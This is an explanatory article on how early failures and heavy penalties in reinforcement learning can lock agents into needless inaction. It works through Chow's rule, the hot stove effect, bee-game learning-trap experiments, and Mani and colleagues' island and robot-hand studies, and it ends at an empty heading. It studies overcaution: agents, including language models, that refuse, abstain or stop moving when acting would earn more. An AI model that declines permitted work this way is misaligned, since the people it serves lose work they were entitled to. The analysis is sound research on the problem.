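# How early training failures can lock learning agents into excessive caution

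## Why a beginner's failures can teach an agent to do nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and a number called the reward scores the result. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to discover which actions yield reward by trying them, as Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their widely used textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*.

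An agent fails most at the start, when it has the least skill. Designers who want to discourage failure usually penalize it, but most tasks also allow inaction, such as standing still, refusing, or answering "I don't know", which avoids every penalty and earns nothing. An agent that runs into heavy penalties early may settle on inaction before it has practiced enough to make acting worthwhile. Once it stops acting, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn that it can now succeed. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a small simulated island where it lost points for stepping into the water, and it ended up pacing between two or three squares near its start.

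### How an agent learns from reward

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the agent's expected total reward. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) sorts training methods by what the agent learns. Two of the large families are value-based and policy-based methods.

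A value-based agent keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation, which is the total reward it expects to receive from then on if it takes that action. After acting, it adds the reward it received to its estimate of the next situation's value, then moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way toward that sum. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent samples some actions, observes the rewards, and estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise expected reward fastest. Actions that did better than the agent's average become more probable, and those that did worse become less probable.

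An agent learns about an action mainly by taking it, so it has to explore by sometimes choosing an action that does not currently look best. The simplest method picks a random action with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 10% and there are two options, the worse-looking one gets 5% of the choices, however bad it looks. Another common method, Boltzmann exploration, chooses actions with higher estimated rewards more often. In Murphy's two-option example, the worse option still gets 12% of the choices when the estimates are 4 and 6, but practically none when they are 1 and 9. A heavy penalty creates this kind of gap, so an agent using Boltzmann exploration drops an action sooner when its first failures are penalized more heavily.

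How an early failure affects later training depends on how the agent stores experience. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, usually uses a replay buffer, a large store of past experience that the agent samples repeatedly. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes policy-gradient methods as learning from each short batch of experience immediately and then discarding it. A fall in the first minute of training can therefore keep shaping a Q-learning agent while the record remains in the buffer, whereas it continues to affect a policy-gradient agent only through the changes it made to the network.

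### Two ways to discourage failure

The simpler way is to subtract λ points from the reward for each failure, where λ is the penalty weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. The designers set the fine before training and don't change it.

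In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the same tasks, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that designers cannot check in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent "may fail to learn anything". They add that even a well-chosen penalty does not account for a requirement that the agent stay safe while it is still learning.

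The alternative is to choose the outcome and let the training method find the fine. Designers keep a separate count of cost, say one unit per collision, and set a cost limit d, the largest expected amount of cost they will accept. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process. (A plain Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task: the possible situations, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next, and the rewards.) Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

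maximise R(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d

Researchers typically solve it by turning the limit back into a penalty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For any given λ, the maximum over π is an ordinary penalised task. The minimum over λ turns the cost limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. λ rises while the agent's cost exceeds the limit d and falls when the cost drops below it. Since a beginner breaks the limit often, the weight tends to climb just when the agent has the least skill. Mani and colleagues report that a higher initial λ makes agents explore less. Their agents failed less often during training but also ended up performing worse.

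*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that a cost limit restricts only the average cost over many episodes. It therefore does not forbid any particular failure. If the limit is d = 1 collision per trip on average, a car could make nine trips without a collision, collide ten times on the tenth, and still meet the limit.

Doing nothing, however, satisfies any limit d, since a car that never leaves the garage has an expected cost of zero. Ray and colleagues argue that constraints resolve both problems of the fixed penalty. Constraints do spare designers from guessing λ, but they don't remove the incentive to do nothing. When training starts from a clumsy policy and has to reduce the cost quickly, the easiest way is often to make the agent act less.

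### When acting pays

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. Success pays 1, failure pays −λ, and inaction pays 0. The expected payoff of an attempt is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ

which is above zero exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). That fraction is the acting threshold, the success probability above which acting pays more than inaction.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after the author of *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper about pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify a doubtful case. The rule turns up in several notations. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works with a cost c for declining, where an error costs 1, and has the system answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c. At c = 0.2 that means 80%, the same threshold as λ = 4, because c equals 1/(1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues,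 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), run the formula backwards: they choose the confidence t that a language model should have before it answers, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (Their preprint prints 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

| Penalty weight λ | Acting threshold | Average payoff per attempt at 30% success | Average payoff per attempt at 90% success |
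|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

Suppose λ = 4, so a success gains one point and a failure loses four. A beginner who succeeds 30% of the time loses 2.5 points per attempt on average, and is right to stop if only the next attempt counts. But practice might raise its success rate to 90%, where it would gain half a point per attempt on average. If the rate climbs evenly over a thousand attempts, the agent averages 60% and loses a thousand points during the climb, which it can recover in two thousand attempts at 90%. That loss is small over a training run of a million attempts, but an agent that considers only the expected score of its next attempt will never accept it.

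Chow's rule treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for a system that has finished learning, but a learner's p depends on whether it keeps trying. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, isolated this effect in language models trained on logic puzzles. On each puzzle, a model could give one verdict without proof for a guaranteed reward, or try to justify the opposite verdict for a larger reward that it received only if the justification was valid. In a control condition, attempts were rewarded at random at the untrained model's success rate. Both conditions had the same expected reward at the start, but in the control, getting better at the puzzles did not increase it.

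Bottman and Oblomkov made an attempt worth 5% less than the sure payment. In all four runs with real checking, the models attempted less often at first, then more often again, and ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of the puzzles that called for it. All four control runs settled on the sure verdict. On harder puzzles, where an attempt was worth 8% less than the sure payment, none of three checked runs recovered within 160 training steps. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between attempts getting better and attempts dying out. The same arithmetic applies to inaction, although the sure option in these puzzles was a bluff.

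### Telling lock-in from sensible caution

Lock-in is caution that costs reward and persists under continued training, although the agent could learn a better policy. That gives three tests:

1. The caution costs reward. Some other policy would earn more under the reward and the limits that the designers actually set.
2. The agent could learn such a policy. The best evidence is a similar agent that did learn one, in another run or under a different training method.
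3. Further training of the same kind does not find it.

An agent can refuse every attempt without being locked in. If λ stays at 4 and no amount of practice lifts the agent's success rate above 75%, each attempt loses at least a quarter of a point on average. Inaction is then the optimal policy under the stated reward, and the agent has learned its task correctly. More exploration will not help designers who wanted it to act, because they have set the wrong penalty weight.

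A model's average accuracy can mislead, because Chow's rule applies to each problem separately. One of the models that Bottman and Oblomkov tested, a small one working on grade-school mathematics, was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. With any penalty above 0.701/0.299, about 2.34, it would lose points by answering everything, but it might still gain points by answering some problems. Suppose the penalty λ is 4 and a model gets half its problems right 95% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 67.5%, well under the threshold of 80%, but by answering only the easier problems it would earn an average of 0.75 points on each. If it refused those too, it would miss out on that reward.

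The third test is the hardest to pass because every experiment ends and slow learning looks much like no learning. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes a borderline case. Its constrained learners choose plans for simulated air missions under a limit on risk, and they can always stand down. In two scenarios they stood down even though an admissible plan existed. An unconstrained learner found plans that complied, but only after a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke the rules.

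One of the constrained learners was allowed only limited exploration. In two of its runs, of 1,200 missions each, it sent the aircraft out 58 and 64 times, and 55 and 54 of those missions ended in violations. The three clean missions in one run and ten in the other were far short of the 59 clean trials in the paper's introductory example. So the caution reduced reward, and a learner free to fail could have found a better plan. It is unclear whether more training of the same kind would have found it. The paper predicts that constrained learners would stand down less often if they had more missions. If so, some of this caution is slow learning rather than lock-in.

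When lock-in occurs, it can have four causes. The first is a lack of data, because an agent that stops acting gathers no successes to set against its early failures. The second is a penalty weight that is too high for a beginner, either because the designers fixed it there or because early violations drove it up. The third is a weak gradient. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the gradient on the decision to act shrinks as acting becomes rare, even when acting would be the better choice. The fourth is that one set of network parameters serves many situations, so failures on hard problems also make the agent less likely to attempt easy ones. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, policies with a separate parameter for every question do not collapse.

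## A learner with two options that gives up after bad luck

Lock-in through lack of data is easiest to study in a learner that has only two options and no skill to improve. One option is safe and always gives a reward of 0. The other is risky because its reward varies from one try to the next, and the learner can estimate the average only by trying it.

Suppose the risky option is better on average, but the first few results are bad. The learner switches to the safe option and sees no more results from the risky one, so its estimate of the risky option stays too low. If the first results had been unusually good, the learner would have kept choosing the risky option, and later results would have brought its estimate down to the true average. The learner is therefore more likely to correct an overestimate than an underestimate.

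Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one. People and organizations often avoid risk and resist change, and the usual explanation is a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty. Denrell and March explored whether ordinary learning from experience could produce the same behaviour.

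### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect appears even if the learner only tries an option less often after bad results, without abandoning it. An example is a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university whose earlier graduates disappointed it.

In Denrell's example, results come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner averages two results, then observes ten more if that average is above zero, or one more if not. It then averages everything it has seen. An unbiased method would give 0 on average.

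After two results, half of all learners have a positive average, typically about 0.56. Those results make up only 2 of the 12 in their final average, so it shrinks to about 0.09. The other half start at about −0.56, but their first two results make up 2 of 3, so their final average is about −0.38. The mean final average across both halves is −0.141.

Most learners also end with a negative average. Denrell reports 58.7% (the exact figure is 58.5%). About 37% of the learners who start above zero end below it, while only about 20% of those who start below zero end above it.

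For a first sample of k results, a second sample of h results after a high first average and l after a low one, a cutoff c between high and low, and a standard deviation σ, the formula is:

expected final average = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

- **σ** measures how noisy the results are. Noisier results put the first average further from the truth, so there is a larger error to preserve. At σ = 5 the bias grows to −0.705.
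- **h − l** is the difference between the two second samples. The bias disappears if they are the same size, and it turns positive if the learner looks harder at options that disappoint it.
- **√k / [(k + l)(k + h)]** mainly captures how much evidence the learner collects. With twenty first results instead of two, the bias falls to −0.025. If the learner drops the option entirely after a bad start, so that l = 0, it grows to −0.235.
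- **The exponential** equals 1 when the cutoff sits at the true mean and shrinks as the cutoff moves away. A learner that cuts back only when its first average is below −2 has a bias of about −0.003, because it hardly ever cuts back.

Denrell's first theorem extends the result to any distribution of outcomes with mean u. If the second sample is always larger after a higher first average, the expected final average is below u. In the proof, the first sample has weight w = k/(k + n) in the final average, where k and n are the sizes of the first and second samples. The expected final average equals u plus the covariance between w and the first average, which is negative because w falls as the first average rises.

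A second theorem shows that if the distribution is symmetric around a single peak, more than half of the learners end below u. The third covers learners that give more weight to recent results by moving their estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new one. Value-based agents update their estimates in much the same way, so the bias applies to them too.

The bias disappears only on average for Bayesian learners, which start from a correct picture of how good such options generally are (the prior) and take the size of their sample into account. Denrell proves that when many of these learners each face an option drawn from the prior, their average final belief equals the prior mean, but more than half of them end up below that mean if the prior and the results are both normal. He simulated this with the same two-then-ten-or-one sampling and a prior variance of 1. In the simulation,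 53.4% of the learners had negative beliefs when the results had a variance of 1, and 57.7% did when the results had a variance of 5.

The two findings are consistent because pessimistic learners have seen fewer results. A Bayesian learner with little evidence stays close to its prior, so low beliefs are more common but less extreme than high ones.

These theorems describe a bias in learners' beliefs after a short period of sampling, and Denrell notes that the bias fades as samples accumulate. In the worked example, the pessimists lose nothing because the option they underrate is worth 0. When the underrated option is worth more than the alternative, how often the learner retries it determines whether the bias becomes lock-in.

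### How long recovery takes

In this example, a learner starts with an estimate of 0 for the risky option and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result (a step size of 0.1). The first try gives a reward of −100, which lowers the estimate to −10. After that, the risky option gives 1 every time, while the safe option still gives 0.

Each further try removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 1. After n more tries the estimate is therefore 1 − 11 × 0.9ⁿ, which first rises above zero at n = 23. A learner that always picks the option with the higher estimate will never make those 23 tries. It gives up one point per step indefinitely, although a better policy is available and very easy to learn. (A perfectly rational learner may also give up for good, if it expects the information to cost more than it is worth.)

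If the learner chooses at random between the two options on 5% of steps, it tries the risky one on an average of 2.5% of steps, or once every 40, so the 23 tries take about 920 steps.

Designers often reduce the random share as training goes on, so that a skilled agent does not keep making random mistakes. If the share at step t is 1/t, the expected number of tries after T steps is about half the natural logarithm of T, plus 0.3. It reaches 23 only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps, or some 1,700 years at a billion steps per second. In theory the learner is still certain to recover, because the expected number of tries grows without limit. With a share of 1/t², recovery is no longer certain, because the expected number of tries over all time is only 0.82.

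Boltzmann exploration, which picks options with higher estimates more often, falls between the constant share and the 1/t schedule here. With the setting from Murphy's two-option example, recovery takes about 34,000 steps on average, and the learner spends almost two thirds of them waiting to try the risky option again.

The size of the first failure matters much more under some of these methods than under others:

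| Estimate after the first failure | Tries needed | Steps, constant 5% random | Steps, Boltzmann | Steps, random share 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7 | 280 | 19 | 7 × 10⁵ |
| −10 | 23 | 920 | 34,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| −100 | 44 | 1,760 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 9 × 10³⁷ |

If the agent chooses at random a constant share of the time, recovering from an estimate of −100 takes only about six times as long as recovering from −1. Under the other two methods, a worse first failure can make the agent avoid the option permanently rather than temporarily. A designer who sees an agent avoid a task therefore can't tell from the penalty alone whether it will recover.

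Because it keeps exploring, the learner still picks the safe option 2.5% of the time after it recovers, and so loses an average of 0.025 points per step. If the risky option really had brought −100 every time, the same exploration would have lost 2.5 points per step for as long as it continued.

Optimistic starting values avoid random choices. The designer sets the initial estimate well above any plausible payoff, so the learner keeps trying an option until enough results bring the estimate down. In the example above, a starting estimate of 12 would have been enough. The first result of −100 would have lowered it to 0.8, still better than the safe option, so the learner would have tried again and never switched away.

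But the right starting value depends on how many failures the learner has to get through. To keep trying an option after ten results of −100 in a row, it would have to start at about 187. If the option always returned −100, a learner that optimistic would try it eleven times before giving up, and lose 1,100 points. Sutton and Barto's textbook treats optimistic starting values as a simple trick that works well when rewards stay fixed. They work badly in changing tasks because the push to explore wears off after the early steps. An agent that becomes competent late in training would have lost that push by then.

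The other remedy is to show the learner the reward it would have received from the option it did not choose. In the example, the estimate would then recover in 23 steps whatever the learner chose. This works for a trader, who can look up a stock's price without buying it, but not for a robot that stands still, because it cannot observe how far it would have walked.

### What experiments on people found

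Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested the effect of this missing feedback with a beekeeping game. They showed 101 people cartoon bees that differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Harvesting honey earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they were dangerous, and avoiding the hive earned nothing. Only the quarter of varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. One group found out whether the bees were friendly only if they harvested, while the other group found out either way.

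After 64 hives, the participants took a test without feedback. Those who had learned only from their own harvests chose correctly on 71.5% of trials, compared with 81.5% for those who had seen every outcome. The first group tended to follow a simpler rule and avoid all bees with one of the two relevant features, including many friendly ones. This group didn't earn significantly less on average, partly because a few people in the fully informed group harvested nearly everywhere and lost heavily.

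Rich and Gureckis also ran simulations to separate a shortage of feedback from a biased selection of it. A simulated learner that received feedback only when it approached kept avoiding some friendly bees. When they gave the learner the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees, that bias did not develop. In a later paper, Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, used the term learning trap for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. Fewer than a quarter of the participants who got feedback only on approach learned the full rule, according to the summary by Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*

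Later versions of the game gave 1 point for approaching a friendly bee and took away 3 for approaching a dangerous one, so approaching a bee was worthwhile only if it was more than 75% likely to be friendly. Suppose half of the two-legged bees are dangerous. Someone who looks only at the number of legs is right to avoid them all. The mistake is grouping the bees by legs alone, because the body pattern would show exactly which half is safe. But a person who avoids every two-legged bee never gets the feedback that would reveal this.

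*Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early losses cause learning traps. It randomly assigned 456 people to one of three orders for the first 24 bees. Participants got feedback either only when they approached a bee or on every trial. In one order, participants met six dangerous bees before they saw one of the safe types for the first time. In another, they met every safe type before the first dangerous bee. The third order was random. The table gives the share of participants who followed a one-feature rule in the final test.

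| Order of the first 24 bees | Feedback only on approach | Feedback on every trial |
|---|---|---|
| One safe type appears only after six dangerous bees | 42.7% | 8.0% |
| All safe types appear before the first dangerous bee | 28.9% | 3.7% |
| Random | 21.3% | 5.3% |

The harmful order doubled the share of trapped participants compared with the random order, but only when participants learned nothing about the bees they avoided. The caution also lowered scores. When participants got feedback only on the bees they approached, those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with 97.8 points on average, compared with 123 for those who mostly used the full rule.

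This is good evidence that early experience can cause lasting avoidance, but weaker evidence that early failure in particular does. The first dangerous bee came fifth in the harmful order and seventh in the order that showed all the safe types first, so the timing of the first loss barely differed. The two orders differed mainly in how much participants knew about the safe bees when the losses came. Delaying the losses until participants had seen every safe type did not reduce trapping below the level of the random order, though it did in a repeat of the experiment with abstract shapes.

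The size and frequency of losses also matter. Li and colleagues gave some of their 215 participants the usual payoffs, and 39.1% of those with feedback only on approach ended up with a one-feature rule. For others they reversed the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees took away 1 point and the rest gave 3. With the reversed payoffs, the odds of learning the full rule rather than the one-feature rule were about eight times as high.

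Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention, but the hot stove effect is another possible explanation. With the reversed payoffs, someone who follows a one-feature rule approaches too many bees instead of too few. This mistake keeps producing losses, so the learner discovers it.

A trapped learner may also fail to notice that things have improved. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) waited 64 trials and then changed which bees were dangerous, without telling their 214 participants. Among participants who got feedback only when they approached a bee, 21 were following a rule that led them to avoid exactly the bees that changed. Over the next 96 trials, 19 kept following that rule, and none of the 21 reported noticing a change.

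The evidence is much weaker for a single risky option, the case the theory originally described. Rich and Gureckis write that this version has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which the risky option's odds changed over time. They report that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, and they describe this result as contradicting the hot stove effect.

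One reason may be that people explore on purpose. *The value of approaching bad things* (Rich and Gureckis, 2014) found in a large online experiment that most people consider how uncertain they are and how useful the information would be before they avoid something that looks bad. The beekeepers who learned only from their own harvests behaved the same way, harvesting more often at first than the fully informed group. Age also seems to matter. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

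The experiment closest to the case of a beginner who gradually improves is in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022). People chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a risky option that paid either 500 points or nothing. In one condition, the chance of winning 500 began at 1% and rose by one percentage point per trial, so the risky option became the better choice after trial 50. In another, it fell from 100% at the same rate.

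After trial 50, participants who saw only their own results chose the better option 44% of the time when facing the improving option and 67% of the time when facing the worsening one. When participants could also see what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%. The extra feedback roughly halved the gap, so the hot stove effect can account for only part of people's slowness. Old failures can hold back a learner even when it sees every new success. The participants who adapted best relied more on recent results, which corresponds to a larger step size in the simple learner.

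### What a two-option model leaves out

The recovery times above assume that the risky option already yields 1, but an option that requires skill improves only with practice. If it takes a thousand attempts to become good at a task, a learner that tries it once every 40 steps needs 40,000 steps, and the failures along the way keep lowering its estimate of the option. If the share of random choices is 1/t, the learner will effectively never reach a thousand attempts.

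The model also treats the risky option as separate from everything else the learner does. The bee experiments show how avoidance can spread to safe cases that share a feature with dangerous ones, even when every outcome is predictable. A neural network's shared parameters can spread caution in a similar way, but they can also reduce it, since success on one task may raise an agent's estimate for another that it has stopped attempting.

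Some agents, such as policy-gradient agents, store only their tendency to act and keep no estimate that they could correct. A designer therefore has no starting value to raise directly.

Finally, the learner in the model sees the option's reward after a single try, but many tasks reward an agent only after a long series of correct actions. If an agent has settled on standing still and moves in 2.5% of its steps, the chance that it makes ten particular moves in a row is about one in 10¹⁶.

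## A grid-world agent that paces near its start and a robot hand that stops moving

Mani and colleagues ran the most direct study of early failure and excessive caution. They first showed the problem on a small island, where the agent ended up pacing between a few squares, then looked for it in a simulated robot hand. In both cases they blamed failures early in training. The island experiment is the better evidence that an agent can become more cautious than its task requires. But neither experiment varied when the failures happened, so there is weaker evidence that early failures in particular were to blame.

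### The agent on the island

The agent sees a picture of a small grid and can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward only for reaching a goal square. If it steps into water, it receives a heavy penalty and the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. An episode also ends after 100 moves. The agent has no action for staying put, so pacing between dry squares is the closest it can get to inaction.

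An agent that trains on a single map can memorize a sequence of moves. Mani and colleagues therefore made four maps, with the start, goal and water in different places, and picked one at random for each episode. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent that gets its value estimates from a neural network. One version received only the picture, while another also received the number of moves to the nearest water. Leike, Martic and colleagues introduced the island in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) and gave their agents this distance, so the picture-only version faced a harder problem than the original.

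Both versions explored at first. The version given the distance learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for squares three moves away, then found the best route. The picture-only version learned low values everywhere. It soon explored less, settled into pacing near the start, and did not reach the goal reliably.

The island is a good test for lock-in because a dry route leads to the goal and each move always has the same effect. An agent that follows the route never incurs the penalty, so walking to the goal earns more reward than pacing, whatever the penalty weight. The picture contains everything the agent needs to find that route. A similar agent learned it, but with help that the pacing agent didn't have.

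### How one penalty lowers the value of every square

Suppose a Q-learning agent kept a separate estimate for each move from each square, all starting at 0, and the penalty for stepping into the water was 10. If the agent fell in, only the estimate for that move would drop. Q-learning values a square by the best move available there, so the square next to the water would keep its value of 0 and the penalty would not affect any other estimates.

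A neural network computes all its estimates from the same parameters, so a change to one estimate also changes others. The simplest case is a weighted sum. Describe each combination of picture and move by a list of numbers x, and let the estimate be Q = w · x, where w is a list of weights. When the result differs from the estimate by δ, the agent updates the weights with a step size α:

w ← w + αδx

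The estimate for any other combination x′ then changes by αδ(x · x′), where x · x′ measures how much the two descriptions have in common. With α = 0.1, δ = −10 and x · x = 1, the estimate for the move into the water falls by 1. The estimate for a move that has an overlap of 0.9 with it falls by 0.9, even if the agent has never tried that move. The same formula holds approximately for small updates in a deep network, with the gradient of each estimate in place of x.

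Two pictures of the same island differ only in where the agent stands, so an untrained network is likely to produce similar estimates for both. Training on harmless moves therefore raises the estimates for other moves too, but the network keeps retraining on falls stored in the replay buffer. As a result, it tends to give an untried move a value between 0, the value of pacing, and −10, the value of falling in. Any value below 0 makes the agent prefer pacing, so the hot stove effect applies to many moves at once.

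Knowing the distance to the water makes the network's problem much easier. The distance is 1 beside the water and larger elsewhere on all four maps, so the network can link the penalty to that input without changing its estimates for safer squares.

Both versions had the chance to fall in early, so early failure alone is a poor explanation for why only one got stuck. What differed was how easily each network could separate dangerous squares from safe ones. To test whether timing matters, an experimenter would have to keep the number of falls the same and change when they happen, much as Liu and colleagues changed the order of dangerous bees. (When Mani and colleagues reset the network during training, it failed far more often and did not perform significantly better.)

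### What a stricter limit does to a robot hand

In the second task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen from a random starting position to a random target position. The hand earns more reward the closer the pen is to the target, so even a motionless hand can earn a little. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1, and the hand cannot pick it up again, so the cost limit d is roughly the share of episodes in which the hand may drop it. A limit of 0.1 allows one drop in ten episodes, and a limit of 0.01 allows one in a hundred.

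Mani and colleagues trained the hand with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a policy-gradient method that Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). At each update, CPO searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within the limit. It considers only policies close to the current one, because the estimates are unreliable further away.

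An agent that drops the pen in most episodes early in training may have no nearby policy that meets the cost limit. CPO then makes a recovery update. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which presents a later method in the same family, describes this as an update that only reduces the cost. Reward does not affect these updates, and keeping the hand still is an easy way to stop dropping pens.

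As Mani and colleagues lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01, the hand learned nothing about the task and did not move. They attribute this to overfitting to early penalties, and write that a lower limit is essentially the same as penalizing failures more during learning.

But a lower limit changes the goal throughout training. Suppose a fully trained hand drops the pen in 5% of episodes. It meets a limit of 0.1 but breaks a limit of 0.01, so under the lower limit CPO would keep pushing it to take fewer risks, regardless of its early drops. If no policy can turn the pen with fewer than one drop in a hundred episodes, keeping still may be the correct solution to the problem the designers set. An experimenter could test whether such a policy exists by training the hand under a loose limit and then tightening it to 0.01. If the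 hand still turned the pen and met the new limit, the stillness seen when it trained under 0.01 from the start would count as lock-in.

At a limit of 0.1, CRPO, a method that alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, reached an average return (total reward per episode) of 7,893, while CPO reached 4,154. CRPO also dropped the pen less often during training. CPO's hand had not stopped moving, but it performed well below what a similar agent could learn.

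### Telling the agent how near it is to failure

On the island, the designers could calculate the distance to the water. A robot hand has no equivalent distance to measure, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network, the steps-to-cost model, to predict how many steps remain before the next failure.

After each episode, they label every state the agent passed through with the number of steps that remained until a failure. If the episode had no failure, each state gets the largest label, H, which is the furthest the model looks ahead. For a state s, the model outputs a probability S_t(s) for each possible number of steps t from 1 to H. If the true label is δ(s), the training loss is:

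L(s) = −log S_δ(s)(s)

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. It is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. To keep the output short, the researchers group the steps into bins. For the hand, they used H = 40 and bins of four steps, so the model outputs ten probabilities.

The agent receives these probabilities alongside its ordinary observations. The rewards, cost limit and available actions stay the same. The model learns from the agent's recent history, including episodes from earlier versions of its policy, so early failures become examples of where the danger is.

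Mani and colleagues tested whether simpler information would work as well. The estimated chance of failure under the current policy did not help, which they attributed to CPO already computing it. A steps-to-cost distribution learned only from the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one learned from the longer history.

They added the steps-to-cost input to four training methods: CPO, CRPO, TRPO-PID (which adjusts the penalty weight during training) and SauteRL (which includes the remaining cost allowance in the agent's input). The table shows the hand's return at the end of training and its total failures during training, both averaged over five random seeds.

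| Training method | Return without the input | Return with it | Failures without the input | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 ± 2,641 | 5,963 ± 1,384 | 6,629 ± 445 | 5,311 ± 741 |
| SauteRL | 3,831 ± 1,783 | 4,094 ± 1,007 | 9,100 ± 2,557 | 6,316 ± 1,634 |
| CRPO | 7,893 ± 2,576 | 8,800 ± 985 | 5,752 ± 1,146 | 4,626 ± 447 |

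The paper does not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations, CPO's gain in return is about three times its standard error, which would be fairly strong evidence. If they are standard errors, the gain is only 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce it. For the other three methods, the gain in return is smaller than its standard error even if the figures are standard deviations. The drop in failures is more consistent, at two or more standard errors for all four methods under the same assumption.

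These runs used a limit of 0.1, at which CPO's hand already moved, so they don't show that the extra input can get a motionless hand to move. Mani and colleagues chose 0.1 for both versions because the agents couldn't learn the task with a limit of 0. They also compared CPO with and without the input at a range of limits, and found that the input gave a better return for a given number of failures.

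An experiment with different sensors supports the idea that the agents had trouble recognizing danger. A simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. With CPO alone, its return was 6.45 with laser distance readings, 3.78 with depth images and 2.54 with colour images. Adding the steps-to-cost input raised these returns to 11.63, 9.44 and 8.13, nearly doubling the return with laser readings and more than tripling it with colour images. Images make the task harder to learn, though, so not all of the lost return was due to caution.

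The model can also be reused across tasks. Mani and colleagues trained it on a task in which a robot presses buttons, then used it unchanged on a task in which the robot must reach a goal. The new agent learned faster than one trained with CPO alone. An agent can therefore start with some knowledge of danger that it didn't have to learn from its own failures.

But the model cannot predict danger beyond its horizon. If an agent enters a long one-way track that ends in a hazard, the model rates the entrance as safe because the hazard is many steps away. It also does not distinguish minor failures from serious ones.

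A separate test on recorded traffic gave mixed results. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) added the input to five training methods and tested the simulated cars on 1,000 new scenarios. On data from the self-driving company Waymo, CPO's car completed 82% of trips, down from 88%, while its average safety cost fell from 2.00 to 1.52. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe this as CPO becoming more conservative, but the car also left the road in 21% of scenarios, up from 16%.

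TRPO-PID, the weakest method without the input, gained the most. Its completion rate rose from 67% to 92% on the Waymo data and from 52% to 71% on a second dataset, NuPlan, although its cost on NuPlan doubled. In the driving task Mani and colleagues used, CPO's success rate rose from 9% to 47%. The input may therefore help most when an agent performs badly without it.

### Safety critics that block risky actions

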